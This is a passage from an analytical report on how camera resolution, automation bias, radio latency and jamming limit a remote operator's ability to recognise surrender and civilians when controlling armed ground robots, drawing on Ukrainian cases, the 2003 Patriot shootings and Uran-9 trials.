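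This result is worrying for armed robots because the people whom the law protects most clearly, a wounded man lying still or a man kneeling with his hands up, give the operator fewer visual cues than a soldier walking towards the gun. The test conditions were also easier than battle, with one actor at a time on an open field in Maryland. The score counts mistaking a Marine for a soldier the same as mistaking a reporter for an insurgent, so it is not a rate of lethal errors.

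A weapon is smaller than the person holding it. In *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, Adomeit (2012) showed 17 observers infrared pictures, recorded at four distances and viewed without a time limit, of a person holding one of 13 objects in front of his chest. Observers needed 2.5 line pairs across an object size of 0.24 metres to tell whether the person was carrying anything, 3.5 to tell whether it was a weapon or civilian equipment, and 5 to tell exactly what it was, with choices such as an AK-47, an axe or a shovel. Adomeit called these values preliminary because the test still had to cover other viewing angles, other ways of carrying the object, and movement.

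At 700 metres, the camera in the example puts only two pixels, or one line pair, across 0.24 metres, so the operator could not reliably tell whether the man was holding anything. The table gives the greatest distance at which this camera shows enough detail for each task, using Johnson's values for the human figure and Adomeit's for the held object.

| Task | Line pairs needed | Measured across | Greatest distance |
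|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a figure | 1 | 0.75 m | about 2,300 m |
| Recognise it as a person | 4 | 0.75 m | about 570 m |
| Identify what kind of person | 6.4 | 0.75 m | about 360 m |
| See that the person is carrying something | 2.5 | 0.24 m | about 290 m |
| Tell a weapon from a tool | 3.5 | 0.24 m | about 210 m |
| Name the object | 5 | 0.24 m | about 150 m |

These distances assume clear air, good contrast and a perfect lens, so the real distances would be shorter. The Droid's gun could hit a man at 1 km, nearly five times the distance at which a crew using this camera could tell his rifle from a shovel.

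### What narrows the view further

A longer lens increases all the distances in the table but narrows the picture. At 100 metres, the 6-degree camera covers a strip only 10 metres wide, so a child six metres to the side of the target is outside the frame. With a 40-degree lens, the same camera covers 73 metres at that distance but shows only as much detail as the narrow lens shows at 700 metres. Robots therefore carry both kinds of camera, but the operator still has to remember to look away from the target to check the surroundings.

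Ground robots are also low. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) compares the vehicle under DevDroid's lighter machine-gun robot to a washing machine, which suggests a camera about a metre off the ground. Suppose a man is lying on flat ground 300 metres away, and his body is 30 cm high. Grass half a metre tall hides him completely if it grows anywhere along the last 85 metres of the line of sight. A drone looking down at 45 degrees loses sight of only the half-metre of ground behind the same grass. Rubble and the rim of a shell crater also block the robot's view, and it can't raise itself to look over them.

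Speakers at a 2004 workshop noted that ground vehicles need more detailed imagery than aircraft, and that limited bandwidth restricts the detail a vehicle can send (National Research Council, *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots*, 2005). Radios and cameras have improved greatly since then, but crews still compress their video. Compression saves data by discarding fine detail, and a distant figure on the screen is made up only of fine detail. Delay on the radio link is a separate problem.

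Researchers often model compression as blur, and blur seems to be worse than graininess, or noise. In a 1981 study that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, Air Force photo-interpreters rated 250 military scenes. Adding blur to a noisy picture affected their judgement much more than adding noise to a blurred one. Processing the picture afterwards may not help. A 2008 study found that boosting the contrast did not significantly raise recognition, perhaps because the camera had never resolved the critical features. Digital zoom does not add detail either, because it only enlarges the existing pixels.

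On a screen 20 cm wide, the man in the 700-metre example is 2 mm across. Indoors, the operator can see every pixel of him. In sunlight, glare hides the difference between neighbouring shades of grey, which is the only thing that distinguishes his arm from his rifle. The observers in the Army's experiment viewed pictures that the researchers had adjusted for contrast.

At night the operator depends on the thermal camera, which has a shorter range. Thermal cameras can work through some smoke that blocks ordinary cameras, but armies also make smoke that blocks both. The effect of fog and rain is hard to predict, and Sjaardema and colleagues found no model that accurately predicted detection in all types of bad weather.

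Unless the robot has a microphone and the link carries its signal, the operator cannot hear a shouted offer to surrender, a crying child or what language people are speaking. Speaking to people near the robot is also a problem. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that when a robot from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps went to collect a 77-year-old woman from Lyman, its crew had attached a piece of blanket to it with the message "grandma, sit down". A separate surveillance drone guided the robot.

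### Surrender in July 2025 and January 2026

Two widely reported cases suggest that remote crews can recognise a surrender. Both involve more than a ground robot's own camera.

In the July 2025 NC13 operation in the Kharkiv region, the ground robots carried mines and no guns. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an aerial drone and a robot with three anti-tank mines struck the entrance of a dugout. The dugout survived, so the crew was ordered to hit it again. As another robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign, and the crew led them away with a small Mavic drone. Ukrainian infantry then entered the position.

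The 3rd Assault Brigade released the video itself, with its operators narrating. The case is good evidence that a crew ordered to strike can notice a surrender and stop. But the published view of the sign comes from a drone above the dugout, so it is no evidence that anyone could have read the sign through the ground robot's camera. A crew with only a thermal picture might have seen a blank piece of card.

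The video that DevDroid released on 27 January 2026 shows its Droid TW-7.62, a robot with a machine gun. As SOFX describes it, three Russian soldiers in white camouflage come out of a badly damaged building and approach the robot one by one with their hands raised. One appears to be covered in blood. They take off their equipment and lie face down, and one looks nervously up at the sky.

An aerial drone monitored the operation in which three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian combat robot, according to Enikos' *Βίντεο*, a Greek report based on the Daily Mail. Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean*, a Romanian report, adds that explosive drones had attacked the men before they gave up. If both reports are right, the threat that made the men surrender and the view of their surrender both came at least partly from the air.

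Much else about the incident is uncertain. Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, notes that nobody could independently verify the pixelated video and that it does not show whether Ukrainian soldiers were nearby. He places the incident near Pokrovsk, while Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, places it in the Lyman direction and attributes it to the 3rd Assault Brigade. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot an autonomous combat machine but also mentions remote supervision. The article lists software functions for detecting, locking on to and tracking targets, but none for recognising a surrender.

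If the video is genuine, it shows three men surrendering in front of an armed robot, and nobody shoots them in the published part. The men were close, came one at a time and had their hands up, so their surrender was about as easy to recognise as possible. The footage can't show how often operators recognise surrender, because a manufacturer has good reason to publish arecorded capture but not a surrender that its operator missed.

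Other reports of robots and prisoners add little about recognition. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) describes a Droid carrying a man to the rear after Ukrainian forces had already captured him. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), Russian soldiers near Huliaipole gave up after hearing a machine gun nearby, and Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. The second case does point to a further difficulty, because soldiers who don't know that a robot is firing at them won't know where its camera is and may raise their hands towards somebody else.

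Ukrainian crews have partly dealt with this with aerial drones. Drone operators have kept surrendering soldiers in sight and directed them until ground forces could collect them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme has also used drones to help Russians surrender, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*.

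Newer operations could make the ground robot's own view more important, because a robot deep in enemy territory has no infantry behind it to notice a white cloth. The Third Army Corps says that it dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 km behind Russian lines and ran them from distant command centres, and that the offensive produced over 250 prisoners. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify the claim, and the video they describe shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the captives.

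### When a safe operator judges better

An operator under cover can wait, zoom in and ask somebody else. In *The Advance of Robots on the Ukrainian Front*, Hambling (2026) extends this argument to taking prisoners. He writes that meeting an enemy face to face always carries the risk of a trap, and that captors using a robot do not have to make a split-second life-or-death decision. A soldier who fears a hidden grenade may shoot a man for moving his hand, but a robot's crew can wait to see what he does next.

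The camera in the example resolves more detail than the naked eye. It resolves 3.3 line pairs across the man at 700 metres, while normal eyesight, at about 30 line pairs per degree, resolves fewer than 2. The camera also works in the dark. A soldier with a four-power rifle sight would resolve about 7 by day, but he would have to lie where the robot is. The Army's experiment suggests that waiting for the man to move can help a great deal, since its observers needed far less detail once they saw the figure walk and turn.

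But waiting helps only if it brings new information. The man has to stay in view and do something revealing, or the crew has to get a better look at him. Driving the robot 500 metres closer at the Droid's top speed of 7 km/h takes more than four minutes, if the ground allows it and nobody destroys the robot on the way. An optical zoom is much faster. A colleague looking at the same feed can catch an oversight, but has the same 6.5 pixels. It helps more if the colleague has a drone overhead and can see the scene from another angle, as happened for the crew in July 2025 and the operator in the 45-day defence.

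The advantage is therefore greatest when a robot watches an empty road or approaches a dugout whose occupants can't leave. Nobody on the operator's side is in danger, and looking for ten more seconds adds almost no risk. The advantage mostly disappears when a figure appears in a doorway for two seconds, or when the robot's fire is protecting soldiers nearby. The operator is still safe, but has to decide from the picture already on the screen.

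## How automatic target detection affects the operator's judgement

When software draws a box round a figure, the operator no longer has to work out what is in the scene, only whether the box is right. This can be a great help, since software doesn't get tired and may mark a man the operator would have missed. But the operator then looks mainly inside the box instead of comparing many parts of the picture, and can finish the job by agreeing with it.

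Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. People may do this even when other evidence contradicts the machine, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Researchers call it an error of commission when an operator fires at a farm worker because the software has marked him. An error of omission is a failure to act because the software gave no cue. The operator may overlook an attacker the software has not marked, or fail to hold fire when an unmarked child is beside the target.

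A people detector marks attackers, villagers and surrendering soldiers alike, so even a correct cue may not help the operator judge whether someone is a lawful target. Training the detector with a label for "enemy soldier" would solve only part of this problem. People labelling the training images can see a human shape and perhaps a rifle, but whether the person is a lawful target may depend on what he does a second later or on something outside the frame. Militarnyi describes DevDroid's training footage as real combat, so it probably shows mostly soldiers and may contain few examples of the people an operator must not shoot.

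### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector is meant to flag hostile people, and call everything it examines a candidate, whether that is a soldier, a villager, a dog or a moving bush. Assume that 1 candidate in 500 is hostile, and that the detector flags 95% of the hostile candidates and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 50,000 candidates:

- 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them.
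- 49,900 are not hostile, and the detector flags 499 of them.
- The operator therefore gets 594 alerts, of which 95, or about 16%, are right.

A manufacturer could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of all candidates correctly. But the operator sees only the alerts, and five out of six of them are false.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on where the robot is. If 1 candidate in 10 is hostile, as might happen during an assault, about 91% of the same detector's alerts are correct. A crew that learned to trust the detector there would trust it far too much on a road that civilians use. A detector that flags people without distinguishing attackers from civilians does even worse on that road. If every 500 candidates include one attacker and 25 civilians, and the detector flags 95% of people and 1% of everything else, only about 3% of its alerts point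 to an attacker.

These values are assumptions, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq produced a similar imbalance. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even a very unlikely failure could lead to Patriot firing on one.

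### What the operator's check is worth

Suppose only 5% of the software's cues are false. An operator who checks each cue independently and wrongly approves 5% of the false ones will wrongly approve 0.25% of all cues. An operator who tends to agree with the software and approves 60% of the false ones will wrongly approve 3% of all cues. That is twelve times as many, even though both operators have the same screen, the same button and the same rule that a human must approve. If nobody checked, 5% of all cues would be wrongly approved, so the second operator prevents only two-fifths of the errors.

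The operator's check adds less protection when the operator tends to make the same mistakes as the software. If each is wrong 5% of the time, multiplying the two rates to get 0.25% is valid only if their mistakes are independent. Automation bias is one reason they might not be, but even an unbiased operator can repeat the detector's mistakes. If a blurred shovel looks enough like a rifle for the detector to mistake it for one, a person looking at the same pixels may well do the same. This is another reason why a drone's view from a different angle helps.

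Even a good check by the operator may not be enough where hostile people are rare. In the first example, the independent operator would still approve about 25 of the 499 false alerts. If the operator also approved all 95 correct alerts, about one approval in five would be wrong.

A more accurate detector can make the operator's check worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts false cues from 5% to 2%, but the crew members come to trust the software so much that they approve 60% of false cues instead of 5%. Wrong approvals then rise from 0.25% to 1.2%. The size of that change in behaviour is invented and probably extreme, but the example shows why testing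 the detector alone can't establish how safe the robot and its operator are together.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe a 2008 experiment in which people diagnosed faults in a simulated system while answering messages. An automated aid helped with both tasks but was occasionally wrong. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half the participants followed it. Those with the most automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work. Chen and colleagues describe another experiment in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they did not use all the information they had.

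The experiments most relevant to weapons are about identifying aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

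In each test round, participants first gave their own answer. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. They also told participants either that its source had been tested extensively or that testing was still going on. Participants in the control condition received no recommendation.

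Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and participants' general trust in AI also mattered. These findings suggest that a short introductory course may raise operators' trust before it improves their judgement, but the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test a course.

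Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could have verified the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the comparison group. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

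Training may explain this gap, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

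A robot's operator may be more likely to follow wrong advice than these figures suggest. The participants had committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas an operator usually sees the detector's box before making a judgement. The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than armies would accept from a detector, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check such unreliable advice more carefully. On the other hand, the survey's participants faced none of the danger or responsibility that might make a soldier take more care, and they were judging aircraft rather than people. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore evidence that military users sometimes follow wrong advice they could have caught, but it can't be used as an error rate for robot crews.

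### Distrust and ignored alerts

People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. If the AI's advice was right in about half the rounds, they would mean that participants rejected correct advice roughly nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes people who had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

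In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. On that account, the passengers would have lived if the crew had trusted the system more.

Frequent false alerts give operators a good reason to stop paying attention. In the first base-rate example, an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 84% of the time but would miss every attacker. Movement detection could produce even more false alerts on windy days.

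When the robot needs the operator's approval to fire, it does not shoot if the operator ignores an alert. This protects a bystander but may leave friendly soldiers without covering fire. Under veto control, where the robot fires unless the operator stops it, distrust of the detection system improves safety only if it leads the operator to cancel shots or turn the system off.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

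Two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq show that a crew can be present and still fail to prevent a wrong shot. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against enemy missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the crew stops it.

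A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado on 22 March while the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment was returning no usable signal. IFF equipment answers a coded radio challenge so that friendly forces can recognise an aircraft. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew had reason to think it was heading for them. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the IFF failure, Patriot's broad criteria for identifying such missiles and weak rules of engagement had all contributed.

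The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists firing doctrine, crew training and "autonomous" operation of the battery. "Autonomous" probably means that the crew was working without its usual links to other units, since FlightGlobal (2004) connects it with the battery's communications equipment. The procedures themselves allowed the mistake, since US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

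The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army considered human performance when developing the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the laboratory's study of the shootings. Crews also had little to check the system against. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon for an anti-radiation missile showed the crew how the system had classified an object, but gave them no picture of an aircraft to compare with that classification.

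*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders then tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

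In the second case, a human command released the weapon, but the officer did not know, or forgot in the rush, that the order would do this. Such a check can satisfy a rule that a person must act before each shot, even if that person does not know a shot is about to happen.

Training made crews less likely to question what they saw. Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard." Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years,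 and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had declined.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. His argument carries extra weight because he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. His analysis begins with designers who automated functions without working out whether people could handle the remaining tasks. He doesn't put most of the blame on the operators, who largely did what they had learned.

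*Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, traces the same shootings to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. This is largely compatible with Hawley's view, since he also complains that the Army settles requirements early and tests them with operators too late to change the design. But it makes the Patriot cases weak evidence for automation bias as a quirk of individual psychology. Crews trusted the system partly because their institution had taught them to, and retraining them alone would not have fixed the bad classification criteria or the confusing standby arrangement.

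### How a robot operator's position differs

A robot's operator has some clear advantages over a Patriot crew. The cue normally appears on live video, so the operator can look for a weapon, a uniform or raised hands if the target is close enough for the camera to show them. The operator also has more time to judge a person on foot than a crew has to judge a missile. And the operator is usually far from the target, while the Tornado appeared to threaten the Patriot crew itself.

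Other differences make the robot operator's job harder. Civilians and surrendering soldiers have no equivalent of the IFF transponders that aircraft can carry. Patriot crews had to tell an aircraft from a missile, whereas a robot operator may have to tell apart two men in similar clothes or notice that one of them has just surrendered. The robot's video can also make a cue more convincing than an icon would, because the operator sees a person inside the box and may mistake that for confirmation that the person is an enemy.

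Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the Patriot problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The operator of a robot that guards a position for weeks is in much the same situation. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long periods while almost nothing happens.

### Evidence for the proposed remedies

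Designers could show operators how uncertain a cue is. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The comparable public group hardly reacted to the difference. A reliability label can therefore influence trained users, but the experiment did not show that it helped them catch mistakes, because correct and incorrect advice carried the same labels.

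A confidence score on each detection box could be misleading. If the display gives 95% for "person", an operator in a hurry may read it as a 95% chance that the person is an enemy. Showing how many recent alerts in that area turned out to be false would be more useful, because that number would reflect how rare attackers are there. But somebody would have to establish which alerts were false, and this display is an untested suggestion.

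A second remedy is to make the operator give a reason before approving a shot. The evidence for this is indirect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding to follow. By that standard, choosing "armed" from a menu would do little, because operators could soon do it out of habit.

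It would probably be better to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the software's. The robot could point its camera at something without labelling it, then show the label after the operator has recorded what is there. The operator would keep some of the benefit of automatic search but classify what it finds more independently. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also answered before seeing advice, and some still switched to the wrong answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helps. Answering first would also take seconds that a crew under attack may not have.

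Training operators to handle wrong cues has the longest practical record, and the results are mixed. Hawley reports that after the 2003 shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to query the system's classifications. Yet in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had not made the training substantially longer, and it moved people out of operating jobs before they became truly proficient. The record therefore doesn't show whether such training fails or crews got too little of it.

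Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training, design and organisational procedures, based on case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defence. That seems sensible, because the Patriot crews' problems came from all three. For a robot unit, training with deliberately false target cues would be an easy first step. Operators would practise rejecting them, and their commander could measure what share they accept.

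## Radio delay, jamming and loss of the link

An operator who decides to hold fire still has to send that command to the gun. The picture takes time to reach the screen, the command takes time to travel back, and either can be lost on the way. If the gun is already firing, it keeps firing in the meantime.

### From the camera to the trigger

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect. It builds up in stages. The camera captures a frame, an encoder compresses it, and a radio, satellite terminal or fibre-optic cable carries it to the operator's device, which decodes and displays it. The operator reacts, the command travels back, and the robot's electronics work the trigger.

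In 2014 engineers at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre in New Jersey, were aiming for a video latency of at most 250 milliseconds (ms). Robert Testa, who led their work on remote weapons, said in Lopez (2014), *Remote lethality*, that people start to notice the sight lagging behind the joystick at about that latency. Current links can have less delay when they work well.

Light covers 10 km of optical fibre in about 0.05 ms, so a cable adds practically no delay. A radio mesh, in which each radio passes on its neighbours' signals, adds some at every hop. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, adds more. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports that signals to and from a terminal on a drone generally took under 50 ms for the round trip, with spikes of up to 140 ms about every 13 seconds.

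On a satellite link, the location of the company's ground station can affect delay more than the distance between robot and operator. In *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025), the median round trip from Oulu in Finland was 55 ms to Frankfurt but 85 ms to Helsinki, although Helsinki is far closer. This was because the Oulu terminal used ground stations in Germany or Belgium. The round trip to Helsinki took 15 ms over an ordinary land connection.

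These round trips run between one terminal and a server on land. If the robot and the operator both use Starlink, the picture passes through the satellites twice, so its one-way trip takes about as long as one measured round trip. The table uses 60 ms for this. Its camera and screen values are based on an assumed 30 frames a second and a screen refreshing 60 times a second. The remaining values are also assumptions: one frame's time each for encoding and decoding, 10 ms for each of three radio hops, half a second for the operator's reaction, and 50 ms for the electronics and trigger.

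| Stage (ms) | Fibre, 10 km | Radio mesh, three hops | Starlink at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Encoding | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Picture to operator | under 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Decoding and screen | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Operator's reaction | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Command to robot | under 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Electronics and trigger | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | about 670 | about 730 | about 790 |

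While everything works, the choice of link changes the total delay by only about 120 ms. Most of the delay comes from the operator, for whom half a second is a fast reaction. People waiting for one expected signal can press a button in about a quarter of a second, but recognising a surrender takes longer, and judging a doubtful target takes longer still.

Links don't always work that well, though. Casparsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks*, sent 500 test packets a second over Starlink from Aalborg in Denmark. Latency jumped every 15 seconds, when the network reassigned its satellites. On average the jump peaked at 74 ms above the mean and disturbed the first 140 ms and the last 75 ms of each 15-second period. Latency varied more on the uplink, which would carry a robot's video, than on the downlink.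 Real video would do no better than these small test packets, so the measurements are a lower bound on its latency.

### How many rounds a delay costs

Suppose a man raises his hands while the gun is firing at him. The gun stops after

stopping delay = video latency + human reaction time + command latency,

where command latency includes the time that the electronics and trigger need. Multiplying this delay by the rate of fire gives the number of rounds that leave the barrel after he has raised his hands.

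If the total delay is one second, slightly more than in the table, a gun firing 850 rounds a minute, roughly the rate of a light machine gun such as the American M249, fires about 14 more rounds. The Droid's slower Browning fires eight to ten. In the same second, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves about three times the width of his body, so a bystander who was clear of the gun's aim in the picture may have walked into the line of fire.

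Bullets already in the air when the man raises his hands will still land. At the Droid's stated range of 1 km, each takes at least 1.1 seconds to arrive. The total number that land after he raises his hands is the rate of fire multiplied by the sum of the stopping delay and the flight time, which is between 17 and 21 for the Browning. At 300 metres, the flight time is about a third of a second and the total falls to between 11 and 13. A faster link would not reduce the number already in the air, which is about half the total at 1 km.

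Testa gave a similar reason why ground robots could not simply copy the large drones that pilots fly by satellite from the other side of the world. Those drones launch a single missile with its own guidance. A machine gun fires ten unguided bullets a second, which he said did not leave "a lot of wiggle room".

Delay also gives designers a reason to let the machine aim. An operator who steers the gun by hand sees a picture about 0.2 seconds old, and his correction takes more time to reach the gun. Tracking software on the robot works directly from the camera, so the link doesn't slow it down. But the operator still judges the target from the delayed picture. If a man has just dropped his rifle, the software can keep the gun accurately on him while the operator still sees him holding it.

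### What terrain and jamming do to the picture and the commands

Radio signals reach ground robots less easily than aircraft because the robots' antennas are so low. Over perfectly smooth ground, two antennas at heights of *h*₁ and *h*₂ metres can reach each other up to roughly 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres apart, which is about 10 km for antennas at 1 and 2 metres. But the Ukrainian developer Burukin puts the practical range on the ground at only a couple of kilometres, according to Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*. Buildings, trees and folds in the ground presumably account for most of the difference.

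Burukin's team raises a repeater to 150 metres on a tethered drone and claims a range of over 40 km. The formula gives about 55 km for that height, so the claim is plausible. But the crew then also depends on the drone, which the enemy can shoot down.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies of the link so that the receiver can't pick out the signal. It most affects nearby receivers. Suppose a robot is 5 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer, and all three transmit at the same power. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so at the robot the jammer is 25 times as strong as the operator's commands. At the operator's position, 6 km from the jammer, the noise is weaker than the robot's video signal. The operator could therefore still receive usable video when the robot can no longer receive a stop command.

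A weak link may also lose the video before the commands, because video needs far more data. Designers can also make the command signal especially robust. A Russian soldier who operates Kurier robots told TASS that they use a low control frequency that is very hard to jam (*Ground-based robotic systems immune to EW when controlled via satellite*). With such a robot, the operator might still be able to fire after the picture has frozen.

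A frozen picture is dangerous because the operator may not notice that it is frozen. Video encoders mostly send the changes from one frame to the next. When data is lost, the picture may break up into blocks, or the screen may keep showing the last good frame. A frozen picture of an empty road looks just like live video. The operator may also fire at a man several seconds after he has put down his rifle, because the screen still shows him holding it. To guard against this, the display can show the age of the picture, and the robot can reject a command to fire when that age exceeds a set limit.

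Starlink avoids part of the jamming problem because its antenna points at the sky, while most ground jammers transmit horizontally, as an American engineer with Ukraine's Azov brigade explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia’s drones deadlier* (2026). Either army can block it over an area, but that takes powerful, expensive equipment and also shuts down a wide range of other communications.

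Trees and bridges can block a Starlink link even when nobody is jamming it. For *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching*, Zhao, Baude and colleagues (2026) drove a terminal about 500 km through the American Midwest. Dense foliage caused one outage of 1.28 seconds, and a bridge caused another of about a second. After the bridge, the data rate stayed at roughly half its earlier level for six more seconds, until the next scheduled change of satellite. An operator could therefore get the picture back after a second, but with much less detail for several more seconds.

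A car passes a tree quickly, but the Droid, at its top speed of 7 km/h, takes about five seconds to cross 10 metres of leaf cover, and longer if it stops there to fire.

A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can go, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it (RAND, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026).

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's tests of the Uran-9, a robot the size of a small tank with a 30 mm cannon, in Syria showed how much buildings affect the radio link. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, reported the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* summarise his findings.

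The designers had planned for an operator up to 3 km away, but among low-rise buildings the effective distance was 300 to 500 metres. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Neither account gives the number of hours or missions over which these losses occurred, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The accounts also don't describe what the robot and its gun did during the two longer losses, or mention jamming as a cause.

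The cannon also had six firing delays and one complete failure during the test, and the robot could fire only when stationary. Bendett qualifies the whole account with "if true". He reports Anisimov's view that such machines would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years, except against fixed and well-defended targets.

There is little information on what Russia changed afterwards. Anisimov proposed secure communication channels, navigation that works without satellites, better optics and more automated control. In September 2018, C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) reported an industry source's claim to Jane's, a defence publisher, that the robot had shown "high performance" in Syria. The source also said that industry was working on the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth. This list of upgrades fits Anisimov's account much better than it fits the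 claim of high performance, but it doesn't show that the upgrades worked.

### Link reliability in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

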